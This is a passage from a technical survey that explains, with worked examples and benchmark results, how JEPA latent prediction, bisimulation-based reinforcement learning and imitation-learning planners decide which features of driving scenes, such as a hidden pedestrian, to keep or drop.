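Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, provide a mathematical explanation of why latent prediction favours the car over the leaves. They analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers but only multiply and add, so their training is simple enough to work out with equations. In a setting where pixel prediction and latent prediction can learn similar representations, they found that a JEPA favours features with a high regression coefficient:

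regression coefficient = covariance of earlier and later values ÷ variance of earlier values

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and it grows with the size of the variations. Suppose the leaves have a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 between earlier and later values, while the car has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3.8. The leaves have the larger covariance because they vary more. But dividing each covariance by the variance gives a regression coefficient of only 0.05 for the leaves, compared with 0.95 for the car.

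This is a good argument for latent prediction when the unwanted detail is large and noisy. But it comes from much simpler networks than V-JEPA and concerns which features training favours, so it can't guarantee what a video model will keep. The coefficient also has no term for danger, and a pedestrian who steps out without any earlier sign has a coefficient near zero, as the leaves do.

### The dot and the background

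A JEPA can also lose an important object because something else is easier to predict. Sobal and colleagues, including LeCun, showed this with 17-frame videos of 28 by 28 pixels, in which a single dot moves around a square. The model receives the dot's displacement at each step as an action. The distracting background is either random pixels or a small photograph. In some videos it changes at every frame, while in others it stays fixed throughout but differs between videos.

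The researchers trained models on a million of these videos without giving them the dot's position. They froze each trained model and trained a single linear layer to read the position from its latents. They tested two JEPAs with different safeguards. One used VICReg, which requires the numbers in the latents to vary across videos and be uncorrelated. The other used SimCLR, which pushes the latents of different videos apart. They also tested a model that reconstructs pixels. They tuned every model separately for each type and brightness of background.

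With a changing background, the JEPAs located the dot at least as well as the pixel model. They also handled brighter noise without retuning, while the pixel model did much worse without it. In this simple test, predicting in latent space dropped the irrelevant detail, as it is meant to do with leaves. But with a fixed background, both JEPAs failed, while the pixel model still located the dot when the background was up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

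Sobal and colleagues explain the failure with a solution that has zero loss. Let the encoder copy some of the background's pixel values, s, and ignore the dot. Let the predictor return its input unchanged, whatever the action a. Since the background stays the same throughout the video, the prediction error is

‖P(s, a) − s‖² = ‖s − s‖² = 0

The VICReg safeguard does not prevent this. Random backgrounds vary from video to video, and their pixel values are uncorrelated, so they meet both its requirements. The total loss is zero even though the latents contain no information about the dot. Later papers call this slow-feature collapse, because the representation keeps what changes slowly and loses everything else.

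A second experiment, closer to traffic, has three dots. One follows the actions, one moves at random and one stays still. The table gives the typical error in each dot's position, in a square with sides of length 1.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
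| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Training on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

No method can do well on the random dot, because the model has to forecast the whole video from its first frame. Both JEPAs did best on the still dot and poorly on the controlled dot, even though the actions make the controlled dot's path fully predictable. Sobal and colleagues wanted a representation that ignored the random dot, but on a road the unpredictable object could be another driver.

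They warn that a JEPA trained on dash-cam videos might learn cloud patterns, which are easy to predict, instead of the behaviour of other road users. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that their results may not carry over to larger models and more complicated videos. They suggest giving the model the differences between frames as input, but add that this would discard potentially useful background.

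### Would the remedies keep another road user?

Sobal and colleagues had constructed one zero-loss solution for one kind of noise. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) proved that if backgrounds are varied enough, such a solution exists for every safeguard that depends only on the overall distribution of single latents. VICReg and SIGReg, as usually applied, are both of this type. A safeguard can rule the solution out only if it compares latents from different moments of the same video.

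They also proved a lower limit on the prediction error that any encoder can reach:

lowest possible prediction error ≥ variance of the next latent that remains when the complete present state and the action are known

The lowest possible prediction loss is zero for an encoder that records only a fixed background, but above zero if the encoder records movements that remain uncertain even with complete knowledge of the present. Slow-feature collapse, where the encoder keeps only the fixed background, is therefore among the solutions with the lowest loss.

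The effect appeared in DROID, a collection of videos of robot arms in many places. A JEPA trained with SIGReg alone learned to represent the scene but not the arm, and its plans were no better than keeping the arm still. In simulations with a fixed camera and background, SIGReg was enough, because encoding a background that never varies cannot satisfy it. Driving videos resemble DROID in that each clip may show a different street, although the view also changes as the car moves.

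*H-JEPA* addresses this with inverse dynamics, which Sobal and colleagues had also tested. An extra component is trained to predict the action from two consecutive latents. If the latents contain only the background, they are identical and carry no information about the action, so the component's error stays high. With this addition, one version of the model scored about 31% on DROID, where 0% is equivalent to an arm that doesn't move and 100% means following the expert's path exactly.

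On a road, inverse dynamics would make the encoder represent the ego vehicle's motion but would do little to make it represent a cyclist. Even if the recorded driver braked because of a cyclist, the inverse dynamics component could infer the braking from how the lane markings shifted between frames. Similarly, in the three-dot experiment, inverse dynamics located the controlled dot to within 0.035, but its error on the random dot was 0.298, barely better than guessing the centre.

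Zhang and colleagues' theory includes "other agents" among the distractors, alongside shadows. Inverse dynamics does not penalise an encoder for keeping them, but the prediction loss still favours dropping whatever is unpredictable about them. In one of their simulations, a distractor moves smoothly and occasionally jumps to a random place. Their model is a stack of JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below, and the distractor's position became harder to recover at each higher level. A pedestrian's position is similarly easy to predict a tenth of a second ahead, but may not be four seconds ahead. The lower levels could still represent her for short-range control, which would handle emergency braking.

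The researchers also tried rewarding latents for changing over time. By their analysis, the encoder then keeps a feature if the unpredictable share of its motion is smaller than the weight of the reward. That share is 0 for an arm that follows its commands exactly and 1/2 for a feature that takes a new random value in every frame. None of the three weights they tried produced plans that did better than keeping the arm still. In principle, the reward could make the encoder keep a cyclist who rides steadily, but it could not distinguish an erratic pedestrian from leaves whose motion is equally unpredictable.

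Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, used a contrastive loss, which is low when a prediction is closer to the correct latent than to a set of wrong ones, called negatives. Negatives normally come from other videos with different backgrounds, so the model can identify the correct latent from the background alone. They instead took negatives from other moments in the same video, which share a background, so the model has to use something that changes.

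This removed the fixed-background failure for both the moving dot and real videos of a pendulum with artificial noise. The errors were close to those of networks trained directly on the true positions and angles. The largest remaining errors occurred when the noise changed over roughly the length of a video, and longer videos reduced them.

Of the three remedies, within-video negatives would preserve the most information about other road users. A cyclist who crosses the view is in a different place in each frame, so her position helps to identify the correct moment whether or not the ego vehicle controls her. Her movement still has to be predictable, so the method would not help when someone steps into the road without warning. Features that stay constant within a clip would also no longer help to identify the correct latent. A traffic light that is red throughout a clip is red in the correct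 latent and in all the negatives, so the encoder would learn to record its colour only from clips in which the light changes. The same problem affects a stopped lorry while the ego vehicle waits behind it.

Gulati and Nemenman tested systems with a single moving object. They say it is an open question whether a similar change would help predictive losses that use no negatives, which include V-JEPA's.

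These training methods select features by how predictable they are and how they change over time. Neither property indicates whether hitting something would cause harm, so information about what is relevant to driving has to come from another source.

### What supervised training adds

Developers can reasonably reply that a car doesn't have to rely on the pretrained encoder alone, because later training with human driving data, collision labels or maps can restore what the planner needs. In *Drive-JEPA*, Wang, Yang and colleagues started with the published weights of V-JEPA 2 and continued its training on about 330 hours of driving video. They then trained a planner that proposes 32 paths and predicts whether each would leave the road or cause a collision. This second stage also adjusts the encoder, at a tenth of the planner's learning rate. If the encoder has dropped a cyclist, errors in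 the collision predictions can train it to represent the cyclist again.

They tested the system on NAVSIM, which scores planned paths against about 12,000 recorded scenes. The score, which NAVSIM reports out of 100, combines several measures:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

An at-fault collision can reduce a scene's score to zero. With a simple planner that learned only from recorded human paths, the driving-video encoder scored 89.0. V-JEPA 2 without the extra driving video scored 86.1, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images, scored 76.1. These results would be unlikely if the representation had kept only information about clouds, although training on human paths could have restored some lost information.

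Supervision also seems to replace some of what the driving video provides. When the planner learned from collision and map labels too, V-JEPA 2 scored 85.8 on NAVSIM's second version, and the driving-video encoder scored 86.1. That gap of 0.3 points compares with 2.9 for the simple planner, though the comparison is rough because the two gaps come from different versions of the benchmark.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, tested how well latent prediction works without any training in how to drive. They used a frozen image encoder, DINOv3, and trained a network to compress its latents and predict how they would change. The goal was the frame recorded four seconds later, and the system chose, from 256 candidate paths, the one whose predicted latent was closest to the goal's. On NAVSIM's second version it scored 84.1 without the safety multipliers and 67.3 with them, so a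 predicted future close to the goal did not ensure a safe path. Using 8,192 candidates narrowed the gap from 16.8 points to 13.6, so the coarse choice of paths explains only part of it.

The same compression network was useful once Zhu and colleagues added supervision. A planner trained to imitate human drivers scored 85.4 when it started with the pretrained network, compared with 80.2 when it started with a randomly initialized one.

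Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *WA-JEPA*, argue that V-JEPA's training task is badly suited to planning. The task hides random patches, so parts of the future can remain visible, and the network learns to fill gaps more than to forecast. V-JEPA also predicts a single future when several are possible. They train their model partly with the whole future hidden, and it generates possible futures and the ego vehicle's path together from random noise. It can therefore generate a future in which the pedestrian steps out, but if it learned the frequencies in the earlier example exactly, it would do so about once in 10,000 attempts.

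WA-JEPA scored 91.7 on NAVSIM's second version, compared with 87.8 for Drive-JEPA. Most of that difference comes from a correction to the benchmark's software. Zhu and colleagues list both systems under the older code, where WA-JEPA scored 88.0.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ActWorld-JEPA* that accurate latent prediction does not establish which plan is better. When another vehicle merges from a ramp, a model might correctly predict the gaps that would result from slowing down and from keeping speed, but choosing between them means weighing clearance against progress. The researchers train a component to adjust each plan's score based on its predicted future, using human driving as the guide. The system scored 94.1 on NAVSIM's first version, but they calibrated its final selection step with feedback from the test set. On the second version, it scored 91.6 on the standard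 scenes and 42.7 on a harder set.

Drive-JEPA's closed-loop results are more modest than its standard NAVSIM scores. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, it had the best overall driving score of the methods that Wang, Yang and colleagues compared, but its success rate was 37%.

These averages would barely reflect whether a system misses the pedestrian who steps out once in 10,000 clips. If such cases were equally rare in NAVSIM, its 12,146 test scenes would contain about one, and missing it would lower the average by less than 0.01 points. The roughly 103,000 training scenes would contain about ten. Collision labels give each example more weight but don't add new ones. Drive-JEPA's training simulator tries alternative paths for the ego vehicle but replays all other road users as recorded, so a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement never steps off it.

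## How representations learned from reward decide what matters

A reward can supply the information about harm that prediction alone lacks. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a number called the reward after each one. Training adjusts the system's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the reward is the distance driven minus a penalty for collisions, anything that affects progress or collisions is relevant, however hard it is to predict, while the position of a leaf is irrelevant because it affects neither.

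### When two scenes count as the same

Bisimulation formalizes this idea. Two states are equivalent if every action brings the same immediate reward in both, and the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent states. Two views of a street that differ only in the positions of the leaves meet both conditions. If the traffic light is red in one view and green in the other, driving on has different consequences, so the states are not equivalent.

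The definition also handles a ball that bounces across the road ahead of a child. Hitting the ball carries no penalty, so the immediate reward is the same with or without it. But a child is more likely to enter the road when a ball is there, so bisimulation keeps the ball in the representation.

Exact equivalence is too strict for real scenes, because the slightest difference in probability separates two states. Researchers therefore use a distance, which is zero for equivalent states and grows as their consequences diverge:

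d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ × W(P₁, P₂)

- |r₁ − r₂| is the difference between the immediate rewards the policy expects in the two states.
- P₁ and P₂ are the probability distributions over the states that may come next.
- W is the Wasserstein distance. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and gives the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels.
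- γ is a discount factor just below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the system takes 20 steps a second, a reward four seconds away counts for about 45% of its size.

The definition of d is recursive, because d also measures how far the earth travels. If all distances start at zero, applying the formula repeatedly brings them to stable values.

This version compares states only under the current policy. If that policy is to stand still, the car gets no reward at either a red light or a green one, so the distance between the two states is zero. An older version avoids this by taking the largest difference over all possible actions, including driving on, but finding that maximum is impractical when steering and speed can take any value.

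The policy's expected total discounted reward differs between two states by no more than the distance between them. A system that merges states 0.1 apart therefore misjudges its expected reward by at most 0.1. But expected reward is an average, and a very rare disaster may lower it by only 0.1.

### A simulated highway under changing skies

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this distance into a training method for networks that work from images. They called it deep bisimulation for control. Training takes random pairs of recorded moments and adjusts the encoder to reduce

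(‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ × W₂(P̂₁, P̂₂))²

Here z₁ and z₂ are the latents of the two moments, and ‖…‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between their corresponding numbers. P̂₁ and P̂₂ are a learned model's predictions of the next latents. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. It has a simple formula when the predictions are bell-shaped. The loss has no term for reconstructing the image, so storing clouds or leaves does not help the encoder reduce it.

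The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a figure-of-eight highway with 20 other moving vehicles. Five roof cameras gave the car a 300-degree view, which the software shrank to 84 by 420 pixels. Clouds, weather and the position of the sun varied. The car had 1,000 steps to get as far as it could.

The experiment compared three systems after 100,000 training steps. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned directly from the pixels. DeepMDP also trains its encoder to predict the reward and the next latent state.

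| | Soft actor-critic | DeepMDP | Deep bisimulation for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

Deep bisimulation for control drove furthest, and its latent space grouped scenes with similar traffic even when the skies differed. DeepMDP braked more and crashed less hard, but bisimulation had a lower crash intensity per metre driven, at about 15 compared with 18.

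The reward helps to explain why the winning system still crashed hard:

reward per step = metres of progress − 0.0001 × collision impulse − size of the steering input

Impulse is the change in momentum. If a car at 20 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian and accelerates her to its own speed, the impulse is 1,500 newton-seconds, so the penalty is 0.15. The car would lose as much reward by falling 15 centimetres behind. If a 1,500 kg car hits a wall at the same speed and stops, the penalty is 3. Apart from any progress the car loses afterwards, this reward therefore penalises hitting the wall 20 times as much as hitting the pedestrian.

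Zhang and colleagues were comparing representations, not building a safe driver, and their highway had no pedestrians. But bisimulation defines relevance entirely by the reward, so even a perfect encoder would reproduce the reward's ranking of what matters. In their published map of latent states, a dark wall, a bright car and a truck on the right-hand side lie close together because each is just an obstacle. A reward that measured injuries would separate the wall from the car, because the car has people in it.

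An encoder trained on one reward can also fail on another. The researchers proved that a bisimulation representation suits a new reward only if every cause of that reward was also a cause of the old one. In their tests, a representation learned for walking also worked for running, but they note that it would not work for picking up objects, because the objects don't affect the walking reward. Similarly, an encoder trained for an empty highway may need retraining before a car uses it near a school.

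### Was it the bisimulation?

Later work casts doubt on how much the distance contributed to the highway result. In *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same reward and a slightly different network. The policy and the component that estimates future reward shared one encoder, which processed each camera frame separately. After 500,000 steps, plain soft actor-critic scored 168 ± 9 and deep bisimulation for control scored 160 ± 7. They concluded that the original network was poorly suited to the task and that the bisimulation loss had compensated for this.

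They also found an error in how the method estimates the distance between two states. It samples an action separately for each state, so it may calculate a distance above zero between a state and itself. Their correction uses the same random numbers for both samples. In a simulated task where a robot catches a ball in a cup in front of distracting videos, a system without bisimulation scored 311. Adding the original method reduced the score to 132, while adding the corrected one raised it to 735. But on the highway, the corrected version scored 157 ± 11, no better than the plain baseline.

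Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, ran a much larger comparison, with 370 combinations of simulated-robot tasks and noise. Of the seven methods, deep bisimulation for control consistently did worst, while soft actor-critic and DeepMDP did well. When the researchers trained an encoder with only a distance loss, it filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained to predict its own next latent.

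Their measure of filtering is useful because it covers both of the errors that matter on a road:

denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between latents of the same state with different noise, and N is the average distance between latents of randomly chosen states. A good encoder has a small P, because it ignores the clouds, and a large N, because it still distinguishes one traffic situation from another.

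Other driving tests measure only whether a representation ignores irrelevant changes. In *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Ha and Kim (2025) collected views from nearly the same spots in CARLA under different sun, rain and cloud, and measured how far the latents moved. At one spot in the town, the next-best method's latents moved 2.4 times as far as those of their method. That is good evidence of specificity, but a collapsed encoder, which gives every view the same latent, would score perfectly. Even the denoising factor averages over ordinary pairs of states, so it would barely change if an encoder merged one dangerous street with a safe one.

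### VIBES and the leaves

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, also use leaves on roadside trees to argue against training a model to reconstruct images. Their method, VIBES, learns a world model without reconstructing images and without estimating distances between states. At each step, training tries to increase

log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(sₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

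The last term is high when the latent state s and the action a predict the reward r well. The first two terms compare two predictions of the current latent state. The world model, p, uses only the previous latent state and action, while a second network, q, called the adversary, also uses all the earlier observations. If q predicts better, the encoder has dropped something useful.

Suppose a cyclist disappears behind a van and comes out in front of the car. Once she is in the road, she affects the reward, so the latent state has to include her. If the encoder dropped her while she was out of sight, p can't predict her return, but q still has the frames that show her riding behind the van. The gap between the two predictions pushes the encoder to keep her in the latent state while she is hidden.

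VIBES pushes the encoder to discard information about the leaves by limiting how much the latent state can hold. It fixes the state's length and adds a little random noise to it. This objective alone would not have that effect, since a latent state that recorded everything would also predict well.

The researchers tested VIBES on six simulated-robot tasks with background videos, changing colours and a moving camera. The final tests used videos that had not appeared in training.

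| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, the best earlier method | 599 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 |
| DreamerV3, which reconstructs images | 277 |
| Deep bisimulation for control | 68 |

VIBES made its largest gain in a task where an arm has to reach a randomly placed target, scoring 930 against 598 for the best earlier method. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods mainly represent what the system's own actions control, which excludes the target. Other road users are like the target, since the ego vehicle doesn't control them but they affect its reward. Being able to represent such things gives VIBES an advantage over inverse dynamics.

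Two robot-arm tasks had photographs of real rooms behind the robot. In the first task, 8.0% of the nearest neighbours of VIBES latents had the same background, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3 and about 1.1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 still scored slightly higher on both tasks, although the differences were not statistically significant and it had about three times as many learned parameters. A large enough model can apparently store the background and still perform well.

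VIBES has not been tested on driving, so the example of the leaves is only an illustration. Freed and colleagues prove that their objective produces a true bisimulation if the networks can make both kinds of prediction exactly and the training data cover all histories and actions. They acknowledge that the noise in their encoder rules out exact predictions. For driving, the need for complete data is the more serious obstacle.

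### A child behind a van

Imagine two streets with the same traffic and the same parked van. On one, a child stands behind the van with only her shoes visible beneath it. At the next step, she runs in front of the car with probability 0.001, causing a collision with a penalty of 100. The two streets otherwise have the same future.

The immediate rewards are equal. To turn one distribution of next states into the other, 0.001 of the probability has to move from "clear road" to "collision", which are 100 apart. With γ close to 1, the distance between the streets is

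d = 0 + γ × 0.001 × 100 ≈ 0.1

This is small but not zero, so the true distance correctly treats the shoes as relevant.

A learning system doesn't know the probability of 0.001 and has to estimate it from experience. If its data include 500 samples of the street with the child, the chance that she never runs out is

(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

In that case, the recorded rewards and next states are the same for both streets, so they don't distinguish the shoes from the leaves. The estimated distance between the streets is zero, and training pushes the encoder to give both the same latent.

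In 30% of datasets she runs out once, and the estimated distance is 0.2, twice the true value. In the remaining 9%, the estimate is 0.4 or more. The estimates average 0.1 over many datasets, but a developer has only one, and no dataset of this size can give 0.1. A developer would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of recording the event at least once.

The W₂ distance in deep bisimulation for control gives more weight to rare, severe outcomes. For these two streets, its true value is √(0.001 × 100²), or about 3.2. But if the event is missing from the data, the estimate is still zero.

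Bisimulation is therefore sound as a definition, because with the true reward and dynamics it merges only equivalent states. The learned version gets both from data, so it has the same gaps as the data. The calculation treats this street in isolation, but a network that has learned from other streets that people near the road can affect the reward may apply that here. How far it will do so has to be tested, since it can't be derived from the formula.

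Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, proved a more general version of the problem. Under the current policy, no two states can be further apart than

largest difference in expected reward / (1 − γ)

If every reward during training is the same, all distances between scenes are zero and the representation can collapse to a single point. This is unlikely to happen to a whole driving system, because progress varies from moment to moment. But any two scenes whose recorded consequences match can still collapse to the same point.

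Their experiments confirmed that sparse rewards cause trouble. In one, a system had to balance a pole and earned a reward only while the pole stayed within 1% of the usual range of angles. Deep bisimulation for control struggled, although plain soft actor-critic could solve the task. When the researchers added irrelevant noise to the input, soft actor-critic failed too. Their version succeeded by limiting the size of the latents and adding a curiosity reward, which the system earns by reaching states it predicts badly.

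A curiosity reward, which a simulated car earns when its predictions fail, could make the car return to the van after the child has surprised it once. Until then, the car predicts the street well and earns no extra reward for going back. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proposes another remedy for sparse rewards, replacing the difference in observed reward with a difference in predicted reward. The paper proves that the average distance between states then stays above zero even where every reward is zero. This prevents a complete collapse, but it doesn't guarantee a distance above zero between any particular pair of states, such as the two streets.

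### Heavier penalties and more dangerous scenes

Developers could penalise collisions more heavily, and the highway experiments suggest that there is plenty of room to do so. Liang, Chen and Liu (2023), in *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same highway and the same form of reward. They left out deep bisimulation for control because they could not reproduce its results with the public code. Their own method drove furthest, at 219 metres, and earned the highest reward, 193, but its crash intensity was 4,023, higher than that of two of the three other methods. The researchers suggest that the cars using the other methods avoided some crashes by not getting as far. But with the weight of 0.0001 in the original reward, an impulse of 4,023 would subtract only 0.4 points, so the system had little direct incentive to crash more gently.

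A heavier penalty should help with crashes that are common in training. It also increases the distances between states. Bertran and colleagues point out that doubling the reward doubles the average distance in deep bisimulation for control. If the penalty for hitting the child rises from 100 to 10,000, the true distance between the streets rises from 0.1 to 10. But there is still a 61% chance of never recording the event, and in that case the estimated distance remains zero.

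With VIBES, a heavier penalty might not help much even when the event is in the data. In the researchers' analysis, the loss from dropping something depends on how many bits of information it carries about the reward and the next latent. If the two streets are equally common, the shoes carry about 0.0005 bits of information about whether a collision will follow, whether the penalty is 100 or 10,000. A practical reward model may respond to the size of the penalty, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the encoder will use its limited capacity to represent the shoes.

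Showing the system more dangerous scenes supplies the missing data. If a simulator makes the child run out in one pass out of ten, she will do so about 50 times in 500 passes. The estimated distance then rises from 0.1 to about 10, so the encoder is much more likely to keep the shoes in its representation.

If the policy learns from the same scenes without correction, it will act as though children run out 100 times as often as they really do, and the car may brake at every parked van. Developers can restore the true frequencies by giving each simulated collision a weight of 0.01 and each uneventful pass a weight of 1.11. They could also train the encoder on the uncorrected scenes and the policy on the weighted ones, so that the encoder retains the warning sign while the policy learns how rarely a collision follows it.

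The highway experiments don't show how well this approach would work, because they included no pedestrians and no deliberately added rare hazards. The approach also depends on someone knowing that shoes under a van can be a warning and building a simulation in which a child sometimes then appears. For a danger that nobody has thought to simulate, the system can still learn only from the events that happen to be in its data.

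## How planners that imitate human drivers pick up the wrong cues

Many planners learn from recordings of human driving instead of from a reward. Nobody has to define harm for them, because the driver's reactions show what matters. When a driver brakes for a child, the recording contains the child, the braking, and everything else in view, but nothing in it marks the child as the reason for braking.

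The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, in which developers record what drivers observe and do, then train a network to reproduce the driver's action from the observation. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) pointed out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that this training takes no account of what caused the action. They described two identical networks trained on the same drives. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road only the network with the masked dashboard brakes for pedestrians, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

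Suppose a ten-minute recording has ten frames a second, and the driver brakes 20 times for three seconds each. The light turns on one frame after the driver starts braking and turns off one frame after the driver stops braking. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then wrong in 40 of 6,000 frames, so it matches the driver 99.3% of the time. A rule based on pedestrians and traffic would be unlikely to match as well, since drivers vary in how early they brake. But when a network that learned the light rule drives, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after it has braked, so its sensitivity is zero.

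Causal confusion occurs when a planner relies on something that accompanies the driver's action in the data but does not cause it, such as a light that comes on when the driver brakes. An open-loop test can't reveal the error, because the light predicts braking in those recordings too. The error appears in closed-loop driving, and a typical symptom is that extra information makes the driving worse.

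When De Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action as a small number on the screen in the video game Pong, the network predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored fewer points when it played. They also cited a driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them. However, it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, though the collision counts varied widely.

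To fix this, they trained one network that can work with any subset of its input features, then searched for the right subset by experiment. An expert can say what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or the network can drive using different subsets and be scored on each. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, so the method tests only a sample. For a car, the driving tests should be done in a simulator, because some subsets will make the car brake only when its own brake light is already on.

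### Repeating the last action

The ego vehicle's speed can mislead a planner in the same way as a dashboard light. A developer can mask the light, but the planner needs to know the speed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known forms of the problem. In the inertia problem, a planner that receives the vehicle's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a planner that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. Some researchers use the two names interchangeably.

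Both habits fit the data well. If a driver waits at a red light for a minute, "stay stopped" is the right answer in 599 of 600 frames. On an open road, "keep the present speed" can be right for minutes at a time. But that rule is wrong when the car ahead brakes, and a planner that relies on it reacts too late.

*Learning to Drive in a Day*, an open training recipe from the AI research group KE:SAI (November 2026), treats this as one of two main shortcuts. The other is steering towards the next target point. Target points mark the intended route ahead, much as a satnav does. Following them is easier than interpreting the camera images, so a planner may do so even when the next point lies off the road.

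The recipe withholds each tempting input until the network has learned to manage without it:

1. In pretraining, the network learns to map the scene and locate objects from camera images.
2. In midtraining, it learns to plan. It now receives the ego vehicle's speed, but no target points.
3. In posttraining, it receives up to three target points, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, while the part that interprets the images stays fixed.

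Even in the last stage, the software drops each target point with a probability of 91%. The chance that all three are missing is 0.91³, or 75%, so the planner still has to drive mostly from visual input. It also receives a camera frame from one second earlier, because a single frame contains no information about motion. The earlier frame gives it another way to estimate how the traffic is moving, although the copycat problem also depends on past frames.

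With the same amount of computation, adding the target points late gave KE:SAI better results than supplying them throughout. The comparison didn't test whether adding speed late also helps. The finished model has 68 million parameters and was trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day on one eight-processor machine. On six benchmarks, it performed about as well as the best published planners trained only by imitation.

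*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another form. The general alternative is to let the planner drive and ask an expert for the correct action in the situations it gets into. This is effective but expensive.

### Braking for what the student cannot see

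In simulation, the real reason for braking may be missing from the planner's input. Researchers often generate training drives with an expert, a program that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator. A student network learns to copy the expert using only simulated sensor data, but the expert also reacts to things that the student's sensors can't detect.

A training set might contain 1,000 drives past a parked van. In 20 of them, a pedestrian hidden behind the van is about to walk out, and the expert brakes before she appears. The student's images show the van in every drive but never show the pedestrian. The student may learn to slow down very slightly for all vans. If the 20 drives happen to share some visible detail, such as a particular shop front, it may learn to brake for that instead. These examples don't teach it to brake for a pedestrian.

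*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this mismatch in the CARLA simulator. The researchers changed an existing expert so that it ignored road users and traffic lights outside the student's view, taking weather and darkness into account. They also made it less dependent on exact speeds, which the student can only estimate. The new expert brakes for nearby visible hazards even when it doesn't predict a collision, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns across a junction.

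The researchers then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each expert. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about two kilometres, while the routes in Bench2Drive are about 150 metres long. The last two rows show later changes to how the student handles target points.

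| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Trained on the restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Also considers the target point together with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Also receives three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Restricting the expert raised the score on the long routes by about half, but barely changed it on the short ones. The two experts drove about equally well, so the gain came from giving the student demonstrations it could learn from. The changes to the target points dealt with the shortcut that KE:SAI also describes. When the next target point was in an adjacent lane, the earlier student steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic there.

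This is good evidence that some of the student's failures came from the expert it imitated. But the experiment changed the expert in several ways at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding road users the student couldn't see. And although hiding them from the expert removes misleading examples, it doesn't teach the student that a van can hide people.

A larger version of the student, with more data and better sensors, scored 62 on Longest6 v2, compared with 73 for the expert. The gap was far wider in a town that the researchers had kept out of training, where the student scored 4.0 and the original expert 58.5 on a version of the score adjusted for distance. In a September 2026 lecture summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger, who worked on *LEAD*, discussed a related test called Fail2Drive, which pairs CARLA routes to compare familiar situations with new ones.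 Several leading planners had memorised how to avoid certain obstacles and ignored new ones.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would help with human demonstrations, where a similar mismatch could arise. For example, a driver may pull over because of a siren, and a planner trained only on camera images would have to link that action to something visible instead.

### Deleting road users that should not matter

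Removing something from a network's input and running the network again can show which cues it uses. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to forecasting models, using recordings from Waymo's cars. The models predicted the recording car's path from a map and the movements of surrounding road users. This task is close to imitation because the correct answer is the path the car actually took.

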